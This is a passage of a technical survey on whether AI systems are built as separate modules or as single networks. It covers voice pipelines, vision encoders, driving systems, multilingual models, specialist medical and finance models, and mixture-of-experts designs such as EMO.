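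The systems differed more in how they took turns. With default settings, both freight pipelines stopped speaking at almost every "uh-huh". An "ok" spoken over the agent led to a registered agreement in 5 of 30 pipeline calls, but in none of the GPT-Live calls. Agora, which sells voice technology, ran its own test of false interruptions. GPT-Live failed 1 of 60 trials, while Advanced Voice Mode, which still relied on a turn detector, failed 22. GPT-Live was only about 0.2 seconds faster at the median. These results suggest that removing the detector mainly improved the flow of conversation.

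At the same time, OpenAI separated talking from reasoning in GPT-Live. Without that separation, more reasoning can delay speech, as it does in GPT-Realtime-2, an OpenAI speech model that does its own reasoning. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 71.8% on a test of reasoning about spoken questions at minimal effort and 96.6% at high effort, but the time it took to produce sound rose from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds. Uberti and Malkani explain that in GPT-Live, a slow tool delays only its own result and cannot interrupt the sound. OpenAI can also update the reasoning model whenever it releases a better one.

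GPT-Live's servers still turn the conversation into written messages for ChatGPT's display, for analytics and for safety systems, but the live voice no longer has to wait for those messages.

Some developers still prefer a full pipeline because it gives them control. In *Agent in the middle*, howitships explains that moving an assistant to a speech model would have meant rebuilding its tools, memory and approval steps inside the provider's service. The developer also objected that the model that speaks must do the thinking too, but this no longer applies to GPT-Live-1, whose customers can choose a separate reasoning model. Pipelines also handled background noise better in Billa's tests.

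### Images and text

As *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) notes, most models that handle both images and text still join two separately pretrained parts, a language model and a vision encoder. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors the language model can process.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) to find out whether a separate encoder is necessary. In their main comparison they trained everything from scratch, so it tested the value of having an encoder but not of pretraining one. With equal computation, models without an encoder reached about the same average loss as models with one, and did slightly better at small sizes. They also needed fewer parameters and less memory. In a further experiment, both designs started from pretrained parts. With longer training, the model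 without an encoder could catch up on text and on documents that mix text with images, but catching up on image captions was harder.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared models without a visual encoder to models with a pretrained one. The models without an encoder did worse on image data at every scale tested, but improved faster as computation increased. Extrapolating this trend, the researchers predict that these models will catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain a recent flagship model. They predict that catching up on captions and on reading text in images will take much more computation.

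The same experiments produced a milder version of the problem that Glasmachers described. Models without an encoder learned slowly from images at first, and then their loss dropped sharply. The researchers suggest that the network initially ignored image data because it could not yet extract anything useful from it, which in turn slowed its learning from images. Unlike Glasmachers' stacked modules, these networks overcame the problem without separate training.

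Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, separated the effect of pretraining an encoder from the effect of reserving parameters for images. They trained every part from scratch and counted the computation from all stages, including any encoder pretraining. The table gives average scores on questions about images for models with a main network of 1.7 billion parameters. Every design except the plain one without an encoder has another 0.4 billion parameters.

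| Design | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Separate encoder, trained jointly from scratch | 44.4 |
| No encoder | 39.0 |
| No encoder, extra parameters shared by images and text | 38.6–38.8 |
| Extra parameters for images only, in the first eight layers | 45.0 |
| Extra parameters for images only, in the last eight layers | 35.1 |

Pretraining the encoder made almost no difference when it took up to 15% of the total computation, and clearly hurt performance when it took 60%. Even when Brown and colleagues did not count the computation used for pretraining, more of it did not improve the answers. Reserving parameters for images early in the network did help, whether they were in a separate encoder or inside the main network. Developers can therefore abandon separate training and still benefit from specialised parts.

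These results conflict with those of Shukor and colleagues. Brown and colleagues suggest that Shukor and colleagues may have trained their encoders too slowly, and that averaging the loss over text and images hid the weakness of models without an encoder. They also found that models without an encoder still performed worse at budgets above the point where Chen and colleagues expect them to catch up. The Brown and Chen studies differ in architecture and in how they measure success, and Chen and colleagues kept the encoder at a fixed size while the rest of the model grew. It is therefore still unclear whether larger models will need parameters reserved for images.

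Commercial developers haven't settled on one approach either. Kimi K3's developers trained its encoder from scratch together with the main network. Thinking Machines Lab released its model Inkling without an encoder, but included a 292-million-parameter encoder in Inkling 2 Small.

### Driving and robots

Companies developing self-driving systems disagree about whether to keep separate stages. In 2024, Mobileye described Tesla's system as end-to-end and based only on cameras, Waymo's as a compound system centred on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and its own as a compound system centred on cameras. Mobileye competes with both companies, and the approaches overlap much more than its labels suggest. It defines compound AI as a combination of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms, with separate components for sensing, planning and acting. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) also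 presents the approach as a middle path between modular pipelines and pure end-to-end learning.

The main argument for a compound system is that it is easier to verify. Mobileye says that an end-to-end system's decisions can be difficult to interpret, validate or modify, which makes the system harder to introduce in places with different rules. In the slides for *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, its executives also dispute that unlabelled driving data alone can make failures rare enough. They made a similar argument in 2016, and pretrained systems still need testing for very rare failures. However, Mobileye sells compound systems, and its argument does not show that they crash less often than end-to-end ones.

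Crash rates could not easily settle the question, because Tesla and Waymo use different sensors as well as different training methods. A fair comparison would also have to allow for differences in roads, weather and human supervision. Mobileye's system does not yet have a commercial driverless record. CTech reported in 2026 that Mobileye's first robotaxi service, with Volkswagen's MOIA, was due to start by the end of the year.

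Separate stages also let carmakers buy parts from different companies. Techtime's *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye* describes NVIDIA's Alpamayo as a model for the planning stage. A carmaker could combine it with perception software from one supplier and control software from another.

Another reason to divide a system is that some parts must run faster than others. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Mobileye is adding a layer for slower reasoning about context and keeping it separate from fast, safety-critical decisions. Some robot designs pair a slow planning network with a fast motor network for the same reason. Motors need new commands more often than a large network can produce a plan, so the fast network keeps acting on the latest plan until the next one arrives.

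A planner and a motor network can be trained together even if they run at different speeds. If the planner passes a vector to the motor network, gradient descent can adjust both.

### Which boundaries remain

Boundaries between modules have weakened most where a system first takes in sound or images. OpenAI removed the transcript and then the turn detector from its live voice system, and Brown and colleagues found little reason to pretrain a vision encoder separately. In speech, the old interface discarded information that later stages needed. In both speech and vision, developers had enough data to train the parts together.

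After merging its earlier stages, OpenAI introduced a boundary between fast responses and slow reasoning, and latency best explains it. In driving, companies cite verification as their main reason for keeping stages separate, but the safety benefit has not been measured. Scarce data is a weaker explanation for the boundaries that still exist in speech and vision. Pretrained encoders remain common partly because developers can often get them for free, and voice pipelines persist partly because developers want to control and replace their parts.

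## One network for many tasks or one for each

Engineers who divide work by kind of task, rather than by stage, can train one network for all the tasks or a separate network for each. Either choice could give better results with the same data, parameters and computation. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel said one reason to expect specialised systems is that it is often easier to build two systems that each do one job well than one system that does both. For example, researchers could more easily build a program that played one Atari game quite well than one that played them all.

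GPT-3, which appeared the same year, did reasonably well on many language tasks, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. A fair comparison therefore sets its cost against the combined cost of all the specialist models it could replace. Users could also describe a task to GPT-3 in ordinary words, even if nobody had built a specialist for it.

Garfinkel later added that scarce data also favours generality. If Shakespeare had left a trillion sonnets, developers could train a sonnet-writing program on those alone. He left 154, so they do better to train a network on English in general and then fine-tune it on the sonnets. Garfinkel noted that this supports general training, but that the finished system could still be narrow.

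### Transfer and interference

When tasks share a network, learning one can help another, which researchers call transfer, or harm it, which they call interference.

Transfer between tasks depends on shared structure. Spanish and Portuguese have many words and much of their grammar in common. Training a network on ten billion tokens of each gives it nearly twice as much data on what they share as training it on one language alone. Features it learns for Spanish, such as those that recognise verb endings, also work for Portuguese with small changes.

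Interference occurs when two tasks need different values for the same parameter. For example, the word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Suppose one parameter represents how dangerous the word's meaning is, and the right value is 0 for English and 1 for German. With equal data and a squared-error loss, training settles on ½, which is wrong in both languages.

The same conflict shows up in the gradients, the lists of numbers that tell gradient descent how to change each parameter. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for tasks A and B. A small training step of size η on task B changes the loss on task A by about

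−η · (g_A · g_B),

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, practice on B also improves A. If it is negative, practice on B makes A worse.

A network with spare parameters can avoid many conflicts between tasks. For example, it can use the surrounding words to tell English from German and process "gift", which means "poison" in German, with different neurons for each language. A small network has fewer neurons to spare. A shared network should therefore do better than separate ones when the tasks have structure in common and capacity is ample, and worse when capacity is tight or the tasks conflict.

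There is also a purely statistical argument for pooling, called Stein's paradox. Suppose someone estimates k unrelated quantities, with k at least 3, from one noisy measurement each. If the noise has variance σ², taking every measurement at face value gives an expected total squared error of kσ². Multiplying all the measurements x₁ to x_k by

1 − (k − 2)σ²/(x₁² + … + x_k²)

gives a lower expected total, whatever the true values are. With ten quantities whose true values are all zero, the total falls from 10σ² to 2σ². The improvement shrinks as the true values move away from zero, and individual estimates can get worse.

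El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine favour specialised systems in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025), but they call this argument "very compelling". They object that it ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. If malicious users poison one part of a shared dataset, they can damage the model for everyone.

### The cost of adding languages

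Languages are the best-measured case because researchers can add them to a model in steps and test each in the same way. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained networks of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested how well they judged how the meaning of one sentence relates to another's. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved performance, especially for languages with little training text. Adding more languages lowered performance in all of them, and average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

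Conneau and colleagues called this decline the curse of multilinguality. When they made the network wider, a model trained on 30 languages matched the one trained on 7. An even wider model trained on 100 languages still lagged, which they attributed to a fixed-size vocabulary shared by every language.

The curse of multilinguality can appear even when each language gets as much training as before. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) describes models that read text as images. Performance on the original four languages fell as others were added, even though the data and computation for each language stayed fixed. A larger model more than made up the loss. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), which studies the correction of informal spelling, a fixed-size model did best with two or three languages on average. By 12 languages, performance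 had fallen by about 40%, even though the total amount of data grew with each one.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments to measure transfer and interference separately. They first tested how many tokens a model trained half on one language and half on another needs to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the first language alone. If the second language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens. Models trained on pairs of related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, needed fewer because the languages helped one another. Urdu and Pashto showed marked interference with every other language in the comparison.

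Language pairs that share a script scored −0.23 on average, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Zero means no effect, so even languages with the same script tended to interfere with each other slightly. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on each language:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β.

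Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The fit gave φ = 0.11, so adding languages increases the capacity needed to reach the same loss. It also gave ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less data of its own as languages are added, which is evidence of transfer.

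To serve r times as many languages without raising the loss, a developer has to keep both fractions constant. That takes r^(φ/α) times as many parameters and r^(ψ/β) times as many tokens per language. Training computation is proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it grows as r^0.97. For four times as many languages, the model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, which is 32% fewer tokens per language.

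The alternative is to train four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages. At equal quality, this takes 4 times the computation of training one small model, while the shared model takes about 3.8 times. Small errors in the fitted constants could reverse that difference. The two designs differ much more in other resources. The shared model needs less text in each language. It also takes less storage, because it has only 1.4 times the parameters of one small model, while the four small models together have 4 times as many. But it uses 40% more computation than a small model for every token it handles.

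Longpre and colleagues found that whether to build on a shared model also depends on the amount of data. Fine-tuning an existing multilingual model on one language worked better at first than training a new model on that language from scratch. The new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Many languages have far less text than that, so Garfinkel's point about the sonnets applies to them.

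### Extra capacity and uneven results

Mixture-of-experts models can add parameters without a matching rise in the compute needed to run them, because they don't use every parameter for every token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared training on 12 languages with training on 200, measuring the loss on the same 12 in both cases. They held the tokens per language and the active parameters per token constant.

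| Sub-networks per layer | Rise in loss on the original 12 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary network) | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

With 32 sub-networks, the performance loss from adding the extra languages shrank by 83%. When Dag and colleagues repeated the comparison at one model size, the reduction ranged from 66% to 84%. The extra parameters still take up memory. The models were also small, with at most about 590 million parameters active per token. At the largest size, training on 200 languages gave better results than training on 12 at first but worse results later, so the benefit of sharing was again greatest early on.

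Average performance can hide large differences between languages. Dag and colleagues expanded one model from 50 languages to 200. With 1.92 times the original computation, the model recovered its original average loss on the first 50, but it was still worse than before on 32 of them. Recovering all 50 took 2.32 times the original computation. Stein's paradox has the same limitation, since it guarantees a better total but not a better result for any single estimate. A developer who cares about one language may therefore prefer a separate model even when sharing is better overall.

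Some researchers find little or no curse of multilinguality. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion tokens of English. The loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. However, the other languages kept their natural proportions in this test, so the added ones contributed little text and took up little capacity. When the researchers gave rare languages more weight, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

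Model size may explain part of the disagreement. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports on models that received further training in several languages after pretraining. Adding languages clearly hurt only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and only on one of two tasks. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), however, small bilingual models learned a second language, which neither helped nor harmed their first. Replacing the second language with random characters also made little difference.

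The curse also seems avoidable in principle. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) analyses the space of vectors in which a model represents meanings. It proves that the capacity of this space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so each doubling of the number of languages adds a fixed amount. The proof concerns what a network could represent. Gradient descent may not find such an efficient arrangement, and the paper did find a curse in trained models.

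### When a task has independent parts

Separation could help much more if a problem consists of independent parts. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied how the amount of training data a network needs depends on the dimension of its task, the number of independent ways in which the inputs can vary. If each dimension is sampled at ten values, covering every combination takes ten examples for one dimension, 1,000 for three and ten billion for ten. In their theoretical model, the data an undivided network needs also grows exponentially with the dimension.

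Their modular network computes

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) · Σ ŷⱼ(Uⱼᵀx),

where x is the input and K is now the number of modules. Each module ŷⱼ receives only Uⱼᵀx, a short list of numbers calculated from the input. If the task really is a sum of such parts, every module has a low-dimensional problem to learn, however many dimensions the whole task has, and each training example helps all the modules at once. The number of examples the network needs then does not depend on the dimension of the whole task.

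The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which real networks only approximate. It also assumes that the network is divided the same way as the task, which the experiments show is hard to achieve. In one experiment, networks had to learn a sum of sine waves, each varying along its own direction, and a modular network trained in the ordinary way did worse than an undivided one.

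Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a procedure that estimates the right directions before the main training. With this procedure, the modular network needed less data than either alternative, although the amount still grew with the dimension. It was also the most accurate on a second task, labelling each of several small photographs joined into one input.

These results come from settings very different from language modelling. The researchers designed both tasks as sums of independent parts, whereas the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. In each case, all the modules also belonged to one network trained on one task. Legal and medical questions share vocabulary, grammar and much reasoning, so the theorem doesn't support training separate networks for them.

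### Specialists in finance and medicine

Specialist language models can outperform general models of the same size. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model for financial tasks. In its developers' own tests, it did best among models with tens of billions of parameters, and sometimes matched or beat models several times larger. GPT-4 came out in the same month, and soon afterwards *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) examined whether general models could do the same work without specialised training.

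BloombergGPT's developers trained it on both financial and general text, and it did at least as well as similar models on general tests. Its results are therefore evidence for adding specialised data, but not for training a network on finance alone.

In a more recent comparison, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. Medical models generally did better than the general models they were fine-tuned from, but the best general models led overall. For two models with 235 billion parameters, the medical Baichuan M3 and the general Qwen3, the result depended on the type of task. They scored almost the same on tasks with answers that a program can check, at 0.598 and 0.603 respectively. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan M3 led by 0.568 to 0.516, but GPT-5.2, a general model, scored 0.639.

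A better general model can also erase the advantage of medical training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two medical models scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models, but Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the highest average of all. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical articles, specialised models and their base models often scored about the same, and only one pair differed significantly.

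*LiveMedBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model. The paper still says medical models use their parameters efficiently, because MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.4%. That is weak evidence, since Qwen3-14B, a general model about half the size of MedGemma, scored 15.4%.

A specialised product beat recent general models in a blinded comparison. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 American physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence, a clinical search and advice tool, with answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The 620 questions came from physicians at work. OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points for accuracy and 39 points for the quality of its sources.

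The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys. Its accuracy lead was smaller, at 14 points, on questions from an independent test. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization" for the lead. They compared finished products and did not match costs, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the model, its training data or the software around it.

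### Specialised data and specialised design

A medical model fine-tuned from a general one usually has the same architecture. In that case, its advantage must come from its data and additional training, not from a specialised design. Such a model is also poor evidence for training networks separately, because it starts with everything the general model learned. The two models diverge late in training, as do the models that Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned for particular languages.

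Specialised design appears to matter more when the data are of different kinds. Brown and colleagues found that parameters reserved for images helped a model answer questions about images, even when all the model's parts were trained together. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, argue that medicine needs specialist models to analyse particular types of medical data. On three clinical tasks, a general language model combined with such specialists did better than either alone, but they made this comparison only for their own system.

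The same reasoning suggests that specialised models will last longest in fields such as protein structure, where the data have little in common with ordinary text. In law and most of medicine, a specialised model can reuse much of what a general model has learned, so developers have more reason to build on a general model.

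## Experts inside a single network

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, that are trained together, and it runs only a few of them for each token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this design the de facto standard for frontier models. The leading models would already be modular if their experts counted as modules, which depends on what each expert does and whether it is useful without the others.

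### How a layer works

A language model represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this feed-forward network with many experts and adds a gate that picks among them.

For a token with vector x, the gate gives each of the n experts a score and converts the scores into probabilities p₁ to pₙ, which add up to 1. The k experts with the highest probabilities process x, and the others do not run. The layer multiplies each output by the gate's probability for that expert and adds the results:

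y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x).

The sum runs over the k selected experts, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token and add their outputs to the sum.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, which gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer's output is 0.64·E₁(x) + 0.24·E₂(x).

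Gradient descent trains the gate together with the experts. If more weight on expert 1 would have improved the prediction, training raises that expert's score for similar tokens. An expert that does not run on a token learns nothing from it. Without a correction, experts that happen to run often at the start improve faster, so the gate picks them even more often. The others barely change from their random starting values, and most of the network's capacity can be wasted. The chips that hold the popular experts also become overloaded, and the other chips have to wait for them.

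Developers usually prevent this by adding a load-balancing loss to the prediction loss. A common form is

L_balance = n · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ,

where the sum runs over all n experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the gate's average probability for that expert. If there are 128 experts and one runs per token, this loss is 1 when they share the work equally and 128 when a single expert does everything. Gradient descent cannot adjust fᵢ directly, because it is a count. It lowers the probabilities Pᵢ instead, and pushes hardest on the busiest experts.

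### Total and active parameters

Mistral Large 4, an open model, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token, according to Mistral (2026). news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that four of the model's 128 experts run at each step, plus one shared expert. If the 128 experts are the same size, these figures imply that together they hold about 1.03 trillion parameters, and that the four running account for about 32 billion of the active ones. The other 20 billion, in attention, the shared expert and similar parts, are used for every token.

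A network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Mistral Large 4 therefore needs about 100 billion operations per token, whereas an ordinary network of the same total size would need about 20 times as many.

Other open models have similar proportions. The table combines Mistral's figures, including those for the smaller Mistral Small 4, with a comparison from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

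| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 52 | 5.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,000 | 42 | 4.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 16 | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | 18 | 5.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 | 6 | 5.0% |

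Developers accept so many idle parameters because a model can store more knowledge in them without doing more computation per token. Processing a token in a recipe, for example, does not require the parameters that help the model recall Byzantine emperors. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) compared an ordinary network with a mixture of experts that had 14 billion total parameters. Both had 1 billion active parameters and were trained on 130 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, the mixture scored 37.5% and the ordinary network 33.0%. On a group of five tests that require written answers, including trivia questions, the mixture scored 51.0 and the ordinary network 41.5.

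### How many experts, and how large

To find the best proportions, researchers have run many small training experiments and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the results. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that efficiency rises steadily as the share of active experts falls. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) likewise found that, at each of five computing budgets, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best sparse model had more total parameters but fewer active ones.

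Smaller experts help only up to a point. A layer that picks 2 of 64 experts has 2,016 possible combinations. If developers cut each expert into eight and pick 16 of 512, the computation stays the same but the number of combinations rises to nearly 10³⁰. *Towards Greater Leverage* increased the number of experts in this way from 64 to 512 and found that the loss fell and then rose.

A formula that predicts the loss also has to account for expert size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* found that no single set of coefficients fitted experts of all sizes. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lets several coefficients vary with expert size, and its formula predicts the loss with an average error of 0.0083.

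The best training settings, such as the size of each training step, seem to depend less on the size of the experts than on the share of them that run. In *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026), halving the width of the experts while doubling both their total number and the number that run barely changed the best settings, but doubling the share that run did change them.

Applying any of these laws to the largest models requires extrapolation. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) used runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations to predict designs for runs of about 10²⁴. It kept 8 of 288 experts active throughout, a ratio based on earlier studies and on published models of the larger size. The agreement among large models in the table may therefore partly reflect developers copying one another.

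### Memory and traffic

Sparse computation saves arithmetic but not memory. The gate may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them normally have to be ready in fast memory. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, the model takes up about 610 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and Mistral specifies four data-centre chips to run it. An ordinary network with 52 billion parameters would do about as much arithmetic per token and fit into about 26 gigabytes at the same compression, but it would probably be less capable.

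Mixtures of experts suit large providers better than home users. A company serving thousands of people at once can keep nearly all the experts in use, because different tokens go to different experts, while one person running the model at home pays for memory that mostly sits idle.

When the experts are on several chips, each token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back, in every mixture-of-experts layer. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* reports an advantage for sparse models at equal arithmetic, but that comparison leaves out the time spent moving data. As the paper's title indicates, the design with the best loss for a given amount of arithmetic may not be the best for a real cluster of chips.

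### What standard experts specialise in

The gate often assigns tokens to experts by type of word rather than by field, such as medicine or law. Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 clusters according to which experts the gate favoured. In a standard model, the clusters matched categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Tokens from a single document were scattered across many clusters.

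An AI tool wrote the cluster descriptions, but a second comparison supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues took 20 million web documents in 24 subject categories and measured how similarly the model used its experts for each pair of subjects. For most pairs, the similarity was above 0.6, where 1 means the same pattern of use.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that "word type" and "subject" are both too simple to describe what experts specialise in. It found experts with narrow tasks, which varied with the expert's depth in the network. Early experts mostly dealt with word forms and middle ones with syntax, while deeper ones retrieved knowledge and late ones enforced formatting. One expert handled coordinating words such as "and" and "or", and another handled patent and legal citations.

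Neurons inside the experts show a clearer division by subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributes to a layer's output on a given kind of text:

I = √(Σ (p · a)²) · ‖w‖.

The sum runs over the tokens in the text, p is the gate's weight for the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activity, and ‖w‖ is the overall strength of the neuron's outgoing connections. A neuron scores zero on any token when its expert does not run.

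Zhou and colleagues applied this to six models, using text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. Random selection would give about 6%. Multiple-choice and open-ended text in the same field shared only 35% of their selected neurons on average, so some neurons that seem to specialise in a subject may specialise in a format.

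These neurons were unevenly spread among the experts. For each kind of text, an average of 13–23% of experts held more than their expected share of the neurons selected for that kind alone, and together these experts held 66–83% of them. The gate also favoured these experts for that kind of text. However, each expert served several kinds of text, which explains how studies of whole experts can miss specialisation by subject.

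Removing such mixed experts whole can harm performance more than removing individual neurons from them. Zhou and colleagues reduced GLM-4.7-Flash to 75% of its original neurons by removing the least important ones from all its experts, and it scored 2.9 points higher across eleven tests than with a method that removes whole experts. These results fit those of Salomone and colleagues, who found that most of the expert groups they tested were not robust functional modules. Standard mixtures of experts contain specialised neurons, but these neurons are not neatly grouped by expert.

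### Why balancing the load discourages subject specialists

Developers often calculate the load-balancing loss separately on each chip, over a batch of only a few documents. Suppose a layer has eight experts, of which two specialise in chemistry, and one expert runs per token. If a batch consists of a single chemistry paper and the gate divides it between those two experts, the load-balancing loss is

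8 × (½·½ + ½·½) = 4.

Spreading a chemistry paper's tokens evenly over all eight experts would reduce the load-balancing loss to 1. Training therefore pushes the gate to send some of those tokens to experts not specialised in chemistry. Specialising by word type conflicts much less with load balancing, because nearly every document contains prepositions, names and punctuation.

The conflict disappears if developers measure the load over a large and varied set of documents. With four equally common subjects and two experts for each, all eight experts receive an equal share overall, so the loss is 1 even though each document uses only two of them. Wang and colleagues made this change, but it only permits specialisation by subject, so they also needed something to encourage it.

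### Grouping experts by document

Wang and colleagues' model, EMO, uses the fact that tokens in one document are usually about the same subject. For each training document, the gate averages its probabilities over all the tokens and puts the d experts with the highest averages into a pool. Every token in the document can use only experts from this pool. Different documents can have different pools, so groups of experts can form around subjects without anyone labelling the documents.

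The size of the pool varies randomly between documents. In smaller trials, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts scored 33.6% on MMLU when all its experts were available, worse than when it could use only 32. The corresponding full model trained with random pool sizes scored 38.1%.

The final model had 128 experts, one of them shared, and ran eight for each token. It had 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture and data for comparison. The table gives scores with all the experts available, and results from shorter runs of 130 billion tokens.

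| Test | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five written-answer tests | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

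Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the standard model. The differences are small, but EMO did worse on the same four tests in both runs, which suggests that grouping the experts does reduce performance.

EMO's advantage over the standard model appears when most of the experts are removed. For each subject, Wang and colleagues used a few sample questions to find the experts the gate favoured, and kept only those. With 25% of the experts, EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. With 12.5%, the falls were about 3 and 15 points. The standard model still did poorly with a more elaborate way of choosing experts, whereas EMO did well with either method. One sample prompt was enough to choose a good set of experts for EMO, provided that it included worked examples.

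They also tried converting a standard model by imposing document pools only in the final training phase. The table gives MMLU scores without further fine-tuning.

| Experts kept in each layer | EMO | Standard model converted late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Late conversion produced some modularity, but less than training with document pools from the start. These losses also look larger when measured against the score from guessing, which is about 25% on MMLU because each question has four options. With all its experts, EMO scores only about 18 points above that, and keeping just 16 experts removes about a sixth of that margin.

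In the shorter runs, a set of 32 experts taken from EMO did at least as well as a model trained from scratch with only 32 experts. The exception was MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, where EMO's reduced sets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages because it does not represent a specific field. We would expect this weakness if abilities are localised, but it also makes a reduced model a poor choice for mixed work.

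EMO's specialisation also matched subjects, with clusters including health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. The similarity in expert use between different subjects was mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. EMO's groups of experts are therefore much closer to modules than those in a standard model.

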